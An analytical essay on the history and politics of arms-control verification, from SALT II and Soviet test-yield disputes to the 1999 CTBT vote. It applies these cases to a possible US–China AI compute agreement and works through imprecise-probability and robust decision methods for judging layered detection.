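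Nitze's test compares times. Let D be the time inspectors need to detect and confirm a violation, R the time their government needs to respond, and B the time until the violation pays off. Verification is effective if D + R is less than B. But D is uncertain, so in practice the test has to be

P(D + R < B | significant violation) ≥ q,

where q is the probability that a government insists on. Neither standard gives a value for q or says how large a violation has to be before it is significant. Two senators can therefore accept the same estimate of D and vote in opposite ways.

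### SALT II and the listening posts in Iran

The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. The United States had followed Soviet missile tests partly from listening posts in Iran, which it lost in that year's revolution. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, reportedly told senators that making up for the loss completely would take until 1984. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said that restoring adequate verification would take only about a year. *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues* (Burt, 1979) reports that a CIA spokesman reconciled the two estimates by saying that much of what the posts had collected had nothing to do with the treaty.

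The estimates were compatible, but senators could cite whichever suited them. Turner would judge only how well the United States could monitor each provision. He refused to say whether the treaty was verifiable, which he called a "political question". White House officials were annoyed, and some thought he had a duty to speak out. A government that has negotiated a treaty wants its intelligence chief to endorse it, so legislators have good reason to ask for the estimates behind any endorsement.

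The Mershon Center's paper shows how easily a treaty's supporter could produce a reassuring number. To deploy a new missile in secret, the Soviet Union would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. The paper assumes a 50% chance of detection at each stage and multiplies the four chances of escaping detection to get 0.06. It describes 50% as a worst case but doesn't derive it, and the multiplication treats the stages as independent. If there were a 20% chance that the Soviet Union had a concealment method that worked at every stage, the chance of escape would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06, or about 25%.

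The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used confidence grades rather than a single figure. Its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) reports that the United States could monitor most limits on numbers of weapons with high or high-moderate confidence, most limits on their characteristics with high to moderate confidence, and a few provisions with low confidence. A footnote explains that these grades describe uncertainty in monitoring, not the military significance of a missed violation.

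The committee also found that some past doubts had been justified. Under SALT I, the previous agreement, American negotiators thought they had stopped the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. Soviet engineers then slightly enlarged silos built for an older missile and fitted the much larger SS-19 into them. Intelligence about possible violations had also sometimes been delayed in reaching executive officials who needed it. The committee proposed briefing technical experts from outside the intelligence agencies on roughly what the Soviet Union knew about American methods, then having them devise ways to cheat. This is close to the informed red team that machine-learning researchers now recommend.

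*SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reports that senators' fears about verifying the SALT II treaty were already easing by late July 1979, and that some senators had begun to demand higher defence spending in return for their support. The Senate never voted on the treaty because President Carter asked it to wait after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both countries largely kept to the limits for several years. In the mid-1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of testing a forbidden new missile, the SS-25. American monitors had seen the tests, and the two governments disagreed about whether the missile counted as new.

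### The disputed Soviet yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. An explosion of that size is easy to detect, so the only technical question was how accurately seismologists could measure its yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how people used one estimate of that accuracy to support opposite conclusions for 16 years.

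American seismologists gave their measurements a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, meaning that if the true yield was 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this adequate. They reasoned that monitors would notice a series of tests above the limit, and that a single test above it would be worth little to the Soviet Union.

In the 1980s, Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. That was possible, but it did little to show whether the Soviet Union could cheat without being caught. The table gives the chance that a test of each size would produce a reading above the limit, assuming lognormal random errors. The last column assumes that seismologists average estimates from three independent kinds of seismic wave, which reduces the uncertainty from a factor of 2 to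 about 1.5.

| True yield | Chance of a reading above 150 kilotons, one method | Chance with three methods |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 13% | 2% |
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 50% |
| 200 kilotons | 79% | 92% |
| 300 kilotons | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |

A 300-kiloton test would have appeared to comply with the 150-kiloton limit only one time in 40. But a test exactly at the limit would have appeared to violate it half the time, so an official who treated every reading above 150 as cheating would have wrongly found many violations by a state that tested at the limit.

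The more serious error was systematic. The American formula for converting magnitude to yield came largely from tests in Nevada, where seismic signals are weaker. It put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. When Soviet tests began to appear well above the limit, the Air Force's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the formula needed a correction for the Soviet site. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Under the later formulas for Nevada and eastern Kazakhstan, half the correction makes a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like a test of about 280 kilotons.

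The panel had in effect chosen to risk false accusations to miss fewer violations. That can be a reasonable choice, but from 1981 to 1990 the government presented the results as evidence of "likely" Soviet violations. Van der Vink and Paine report that with the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still measured above 150 kilotons, but all were within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union was complying.

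President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with CORRTEX, a cable that inspectors lowered into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable at a speed that indicated the yield. His administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for this method. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismometers would do about as well. During a joint experiment that year, CORRTEX reportedly measured an American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and the Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured it at 140 kilotons.

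CORRTEX needs advance notice of the explosion, so it can't detect secret tests. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues liked it for that reason, since it took time away from work on a complete test ban. Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether test limits were verifiable also opposed further limits. Paine had an interest too, as he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan and sued the US government for test data. But their article's main technical claim has independent support. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian station had measured four of them using a suitable type of wave, and its measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30%.

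The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, after negotiators added detailed verification measures. By then the Soviet Union was also admitting foreign seismic stations.

### The Senate's vote in 1999

In October 1999, the U.S. Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed two thirds. The hearing record lists letters against the treaty from six former defence secretaries and Henry Kissinger. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect other countries' tests or keep its own weapons reliable without testing.

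Supporters pointed to a monitoring system designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, was worried about smaller ones. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes his testimony that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it gave up all tests that produce a nuclear yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. This argument relied on the supporters' estimate of what the system could detect, so Robinson didn't need to dispute it.

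The supporters' estimate has held up well, since the finished parts of the system can detect explosions smaller than one kiloton in most places. Robinson's concern has also gained some support. In 2020 the State Department concluded from secret evidence that Russia had carried out experiments that produced nuclear yield, though it didn't know how many, if any, had taken place in 2019. The Biden administration repeated the finding, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which published Schneider's paper.

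The American accusation that China conducted a nuclear test in June 2020 is harder to assess. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that the Norwegian foundation NORSAR found a signal with some features of an explosion but said that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it.

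Whether such tests matter is a separate dispute. Liang cites the National Research Council's view that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and that those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. Schneider quotes a former head of Los Alamos as saying that most new designs would need tests of one to ten kilotons. Senators can use these figures to justify voting for or against the treaty, depending on whether they count only a new strategic warhead as "militarily significant" or also any improvement to a small weapon.

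Accusers may also have other motives. The American official who accused China had just mentioned President Trump's plan to resume American testing, and The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* argues that even contested claims can help justify resuming tests. This possible motive is a reason to ask for the evidence, but it doesn't make the accusation false.

### Gallagher's political settlement

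In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher traces these arguments from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the assumptions about verification behind American policy shaped domestic debate in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. Interests conflict within governments as well as between them, so a treaty needs a coalition at home that will accept verification terms the other side also accepts.

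According to Daley's summary of her history, technical evidence limits the plausible range of estimates, and politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. Politicians can also exploit real uncertainty. It was possible to muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a cavity, but opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard this would be to do. Better seismology reduced the disagreement but did not end it.

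Gallagher's account fits the yield dispute best, since the government's position changed much more than the measurements did. It fits the SS-19 dispute less well, because the doubters there had found a real gap in the agreement that no political settlement would have closed.

### Daley's loop

Daley applies this history to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computing. He argues that trying to improve verification could make agreement harder. Suppose hourly power readings from declared data centres would give inspectors an 80% chance of detecting a forbidden run. The inspected state fears that these readings would reveal when its laboratories start and stop experiments, so it offers daily totals instead, which lower the chance of detection to 60%. Opponents in the other country's legislature point to the 40% chance of a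 miss and demand 90% detection, which would require readings every minute, although the inspected state has already refused hourly ones.

AI could speed up this loop. Software that extracts more evidence of cheating from the same data can also extract more secrets, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The state also has to consider what future models might learn from stored readings. Trust would be low from the start. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that talks on AI incidents are going ahead amid accusations of AI theft.

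The case for this loop rests on analogy, and nobody has yet negotiated an AI agreement that could test it. The nuclear record suggests that governments can escape such a loop. The Soviet government refused more than three inspections in 1963 but let American seismologists install stations around its main test site in 1986, mainly because Soviet politics had changed.

Nitze's test may also become harder to pass during an AI agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop improving their best AI systems but keep adding chips. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it did so two years later. If detection and response together took seven months, verification would be effective at first but would fail before month 19. These figures come from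 an illustrative scenario with assumed growth rates, so the trend is more reliable than the exact dates. A legislature that approved the monitoring in the first year would have reason to reconsider it in the second.

### Would better procedures help?

Daley suggests agreeing on threat models, which describe what a cheater can do and spend, before testing begins. This would stop opponents from inventing a more capable cheater each time a verification layer passed a test. But the SS-19 was outside American negotiators' threat model, and a fixed list of evasions can omit such cases just as a fixed test can. The parties would need a way to add new evasions, perhaps by requiring anyone who proposes one to show that it works at a price a state would pay. Daley also wants demands for more access to be based on tested evidence.

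He also wants testers to disclose their funding. Disclosure is easy and would help readers judge a power monitor tested by the company that sells it, but it would have helped little in the 1980s, when the weapons laboratories' opposition to a test ban was already well known.

Independent replication has a stronger record. Outsiders showed that seismometers could match CORRTEX, and they could check the measurements against the published Soviet yields. But replication depends on access to data, and the US government refused to release the yields that Moscow had given it for six other tests. Researchers can already repeat some power-monitoring tests because the recordings are public, but they couldn't repeat a classified trial at a government data centre.

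Published uncertainty ranges would help only if they were hard to misread. The factor of two was a published range, and officials misread it as room to cheat. Testers should publish the chance of an alarm for violations of several sizes, as in the table of yields, along with the chance of a false alarm. They should also keep their best estimate separate from any safety margin. The 1977 panel combined the two in one correction, and the safety margin later looked like evidence against the Soviet Union.

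Full publication carries a risk, because verification research can also guide evaders, as Scher acknowledges. Daley would let a panel that both sides trust run the sensitive tests in private and release only its conclusions and ranges. This might satisfy two governments but not a legislature, whose members would have to take the panel's word. Letting a few sceptical legislators see the full results, as the Senate's intelligence committee did with SALT II, would partly address this problem.

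To reduce the fear of espionage, Daley proposes letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he says nobody has shown that these methods would work against a state across a whole agreement. His proposal also couldn't control what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

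None of these procedures would determine what probability of detection Washington or Beijing should demand. In November 2026, Shih and colleagues, who include American and Chinese researchers, set out ways to turn the aims of an AI agreement into claims that each side can check. In their abstract, they refer to "greater confidence" in compliance but set no minimum level of assurance. They leave "mutually acceptable arrangements" there to further research, testing and discussion with the authorities and companies that would have to carry them out.

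## How should an agreement be judged when the estimates are this uncertain?

Suppose analysts know only that an agreement has three verification layers, each with a detection probability between 0.3 and 0.8. They could take the midpoint, 0.55, assume that the layers are independent, and report a combined detection probability of 0.91. A minister who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether it came from thousands of realistic trials or from a guess. The minister also wouldn't know that it would fall to 0.66 if each layer were at the bottom of its range.

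The alternative is imprecise probability, which means using a range or a set of probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify a single one.

### Ranges, sets and boxes

The simplest way to express an uncertain probability is as an interval, such as "between 0.3 and 0.8". Intervals leave out how the layers are related. If whistleblowing and interviews both depend on how well a state vets its staff, their detection probabilities might both be 0.3 or both be 0.8. A set of probabilities can contain just those two cases, while separate intervals would also allow one layer to be strong and the other weak.

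The statistician Peter Walley set out much of the theory of such sets in a 1991 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. Each member updates on new evidence by Bayes' rule, and the updated opinions form the new set.

A probability box puts upper and lower bounds on a whole distribution. For example, analysts might say that the chance of finding a hidden data centre is between 10% and 40% within three months, and between 30% and 80% within a year. They can build a box from very little information. In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) builds one for the infection rate among imported animals from a minimum of 0.0002, a median of 0.0016 and a maximum of 0.0032. Those three numbers imply only that the chance of a rate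 below 0.001 is between 0 and 50%.

### When nobody knows how the layers depend on each other

If the three layers are independent, the combined detection probability is between 0.66 (all at 0.3) and 0.99 (all at 0.8). Without that assumption, probability theory guarantees only that

max(p₁, p₂, p₃) ≤ P ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂ + p₃).

P, the probability that at least one layer catches a violation, is lowest when the best layer catches everything the others catch, and it then equals that layer's own detection probability. P is highest when the layers overlap as little as possible, and it then equals the sum of their probabilities, up to a maximum of 1. Three layers at 0.3 could therefore give anything from 0.3 to 0.9, and three at 0.8 anything from 0.8 to 1. If each layer could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, P could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

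The table shows how much different kinds of knowledge narrow that range. The last column gives the gain that the agreement would deter even at the bottom of the range.

| What analysts know | Combined detection probability | Gain deterred in the worst case, as a multiple of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about dependence | 0.30 to 1 | 0.4 |
| The layers tend to fail together | 0.30 to 0.99 | 0.4 |
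| One layer is exactly 0.55, but nothing about dependence | 0.55 to 1 | 1.2 |
| The layers are independent, apart from a common-cause failure with a chance of at most 10% | 0.59 to 0.99 | 1.4 |
| The layers are independent | 0.66 to 0.99 | 1.9 |

Establishing that the layers are independent narrows the range more than learning that one layer's detection probability is exactly 0.55. An exact figure for one layer would raise the bottom of the range further than independence does only if it were above 0.66, and a figure of 0.3 would not change the range at all. Evidence that the layers tend to fail together is almost useless without an upper limit on how often a common cause makes them do so. Analysts might get that limit by checking whether the layers share suppliers, staff or signature schemes.

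Iskandar argues that independence is a substantive assumption, which analysts should make only when they can defend it. But dropping the assumption doesn't always change the result much. In Iskandar's animal-inspection model, the chance of a large loss is between 0 and 48% if all the inputs are independent, and between 0 and 53% if nobody knows how the inputs describing the disease are related to those describing the test. The increase is probably small because the ranges for the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak were already so wide. The table shows that dependence matters much more for layered verification.

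### Does the range settle the decision?

A government can judge an agreement without a precise detection probability if the whole range of estimates is on one side of the deterrence threshold. If a state would lose four times as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating, a detection probability above 0.2 is enough to deter it. If the estimate stays above 0.2 whatever the dependence between the verification layers, the agreement passes, and the government can decide without more research on them.

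If the gain is four times the loss, the threshold is 0.8. Every range in the table spans that value, so the estimates can't show whether the agreement passes. At a threshold of 0.5, the agreement passes if the layers are independent or nearly so, but the result is uncertain if their dependence is unknown.

These conclusions hold only if the 0.3 to 0.8 range applies to violations a state would choose to attempt, not to the results of fixed tests.

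Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on, usually by changing one at a time. Suppose the threshold is a detection probability of 0.8, and analysts start from three independent layers at 0.55 each, which give a combined probability of 0.91. Lowering one layer to 0.3 reduces the result to 0.86, and adding a 10% chance of a common-cause failure instead reduces it to 0.82. Both results are above the threshold, so the agreement passes both tests.

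A joint analysis changes several assumptions together. The result is 0.78 with two layers at 0.3, and 0.77 with one layer at 0.3 and the common cause. Any two unfavorable assumptions are therefore enough to make the agreement fail, which testing them one at a time could not show.

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) gives a fuller example, using an earlier version of Iskandar's inspection problem. Officials test 10 animals from a herd of 250, and the analyst calculates what is essentially the chance that a disease gets through and causes an outbreak. That chance depends on the average infection rate the analyst expects and on how confident the analyst is in that average. When both settings start at their lowest values, changing only the confidence raises the chance from 3.0% to 4.5%, while changing only the average raises it to 37%.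 Changing both raises it to 50%, so the confidence setting matters a good deal when the expected infection rate is high, even though it looks unimportant when changed alone.

### Looking for the conditions under which an agreement fails

Robust decision-making extends joint analysis to the design of the agreement. Analysts run a proposed agreement through thousands of combinations of assumptions, without saying how likely each one is, and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the design and test it again.

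With three equal layers and a threshold of 0.8, the agreement fails if each layer's detection probability is below about 0.42, even without a common cause. It also fails if the chance of a common-cause failure is 20% or more, however good the layers are. A negotiator might therefore look for a fourth layer that the common cause can't affect. If the three layers each have a detection probability of 0.8 and the chance of a common-cause failure is 20%, a fourth layer with a detection probability of only 0.3 would raise the combined figure from 0.79 to 0.86.

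Info-gap analysis measures how wrong the best estimate can be before the agreement fails. Analysts consider larger and larger errors in every direction from that estimate. The agreement's robustness is the largest error at which it still meets the requirement in every case. If the best estimate of the detection probability is 0.55 for each of three independent layers, and each layer needs about 0.42 to meet the requirement, the robustness is about 0.13. A government could use this measure to compare two draft agreements without assigning probabilities to the errors.

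Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, objects that the method examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is probably poor, so the truth may lie far outside that neighbourhood. The result also doesn't depend on how wide the full range of possibilities is. In the example, the robustness is 0.13 whether the layers could be as low as 0.3 or zero. If analysts started from a developer's laboratory figure of 0.95, the robustness would be 0.53, and the agreement would look very safe even if an adaptive adversary could reduce each layer to 0.1.

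Yakov Ben-Haim, who developed info-gap theory, presented it as radically different from earlier decision theories. Sniedovich proves that it is a special case of a worst-case rule that Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s. The theory can still be useful, but analysts should compare the robustness with errors that have occurred. The image detector's claimed detection rate of 71% fell to zero under an adaptive attack, a much larger error than an allowance of 0.13 would cover.

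### Which test should come first?

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Suppose two layers each have a known detection probability of 0.8, and a third has one somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. The layers are independent except for a 25% chance of a shared flaw, perhaps in a signature scheme, that would let the inspected state defeat all three. The threshold is again 0.8.

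Testing the third layer would not change the decision, though engineers may want to test it because it has the widest range. If there is no shared flaw, the combined detection probability is 0.97 with the third layer at 0.3 and 0.99 with it at 0.8. If there is a shared flaw, the third layer doesn't help.

A search for the shared flaw is worth a lot. Say that a sound agreement would benefit the government by $10 billion, and one that the other side could evade would cost it $20 billion. Signing now is worth, on average,

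0.75 × $10 billion − 0.25 × $20 billion = $2.5 billion.

Now suppose a red team would find the flaw 60% of the time if it exists, and the government would refuse to sign if the team found it. The chance of signing a flawed agreement falls from 25% to 10%, and the average value rises to $5.5 billion. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to $3 billion for the search, or more if engineers could repair the flaw.

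The 25% chance of a flaw is itself a guess. If the true chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, signing now could bring anything from a gain of $8.5 billion to a loss of $5 billion, so the government can't tell whether to sign. But the search is worth at least $600 million throughout that range, so the government can be confident that spending $50 million on it is worthwhile.

### Worst case or average?

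Sometimes a government has to decide before anyone can do more tests. In the earlier example, three independent layers each have a detection probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.8. Under a worst-case rule, the government uses the bottom of the combined range, 0.66, and rejects the agreement. It would accept the agreement if it used the average combined detection probability, which is 0.91 when every value between 0.3 and 0.8 is equally likely for each layer. If the three layers are also all good or all bad together, the average is 0.88.

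The worst-case rule can be far too cautious. Sniedovich imagines a choice between envelopes, one holding $201 or $202 and another holding anything from $2 to several million. Someone following the rule would take the first, giving up a chance of millions to avoid being about $200 worse off. In a treaty debate, the rule would also give great power to whoever sets the bottom of the range. An opponent could block almost any agreement by insisting that the layers' detection probabilities might be 0.1.

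Averaging the detection probabilities can make an agreement look more reliable than it is, because it ignores the selection effect. If the layers are all good or all bad together, there is a 23% chance that they are below 0.42 and the agreement fails to meet the threshold, even though the average is 0.88. A careful Bayesian would therefore work out what the state would do at each possible detection probability and average the consequences, instead of averaging the probabilities first.

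Different decision rules can lead to the same choice. In Troffaes and Gosling's example of testing animals for infection, the worst-case rule leads to testing 10 animals for infection rates of up to about 0.0015. Averaging with an expected rate of 0.0016 also gives 10, as does info-gap analysis, which they prove agrees with the worst-case rule under fairly mild conditions. They also try maximality, a more permissive rule that rejects an option only if another option is better under every probability in the set. It allows testing any number of animals from 1 to 10. A government that used maximality to judge a treaty might learn only that signing and refusing were both acceptable.

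### Can a decision avoid a single probability?

Strict Bayesians think a rational decision-maker needs a single probability. A government that signs an agreement has acted as if the detection probability were high enough, so it may as well state its estimate.

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues for this with two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. But someone who puts the chance of rain between 10% and 80% could refuse each bet, because each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range. Using the midpoint, 45%, would prevent the mistake, but Elga objects that the range would then serve no purpose, since the person would bet exactly like someone with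 a precise probability.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler and others replied that at least one decision rule for sets of probabilities forbids refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in an erratum. Other philosophers think refusing both can be reasonable. Someone using a worst-case rule would reject each bet on its own but accept the two together, so a government using such a rule should judge related measures as a package.

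A second objection is that new evidence can make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a layer is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and an informant reports that it is sound. The probability that it is sound now equals the chance that the informant is right. If inspectors know nothing about that chance, their estimate goes from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0 and 1. The same would have happened if the informant had reported a flaw. The statistician I. J. Good showed that, for an ordinary Bayesian, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Dilation casts doubt on whether this is also true for sets of probabilities.

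Dilation is less strange than it sounds, because the inspectors never knew how reliable the informant was, and this began to matter only when they had a report to interpret. If they know that the informant is right between 50% and 90% of the time, a report that the layer is sound gives a range of 0.5 to 0.9, and a report of a flaw gives 0.1 to 0.5. Both ranges are less precise than the original 0.5, but the first extends above it and the second below it, and the inspectors can narrow them by checking the informant's record. Eva and Stern also show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that evidence can make people less opinionated under a much broader class of theories, so the effect isn't limited to imprecise probability.

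A more practical drawback of very wide ranges is that evidence may not narrow them. Suppose a layer has a detection probability of either 0.9 or 0.3, and inspectors catch three planted violations out of three. An analyst who had put the chance of the stronger layer between 0.1 and 0.9 would now put it between 0.75 and 0.996. An analyst who had started with the full range from 0 to 1 would still have it, however many planted violations the inspectors caught. Analysts who use sets therefore have to rule out the most extreme opinions at the start, and should say why.

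Defenders of sets of probabilities reply to strict Bayesians that evidence sometimes supports no particular number. Elga notes that the philosopher Mark Kaplan calls the demand for one "the sin of false precision". A verification layer that caught 500 of 1,000 realistic violations and one that nobody has tested could both receive a detection probability of 0.5, although a government should treat them very differently.

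Bayesians answer that new evidence would change the estimate for an untested layer more than the estimate for a tested one. Starting from a uniform prior, one more detection would raise the tested layer's estimate from 0.500 to 0.5005 and the untested layer's from 0.50 to 0.67. This is a good answer for an analyst who has the whole model, but a legislator who sees only the published 0.5 can't tell which kind of layer it describes. Analysts who prefer a single figure should therefore still publish the range and the number of trials behind it.
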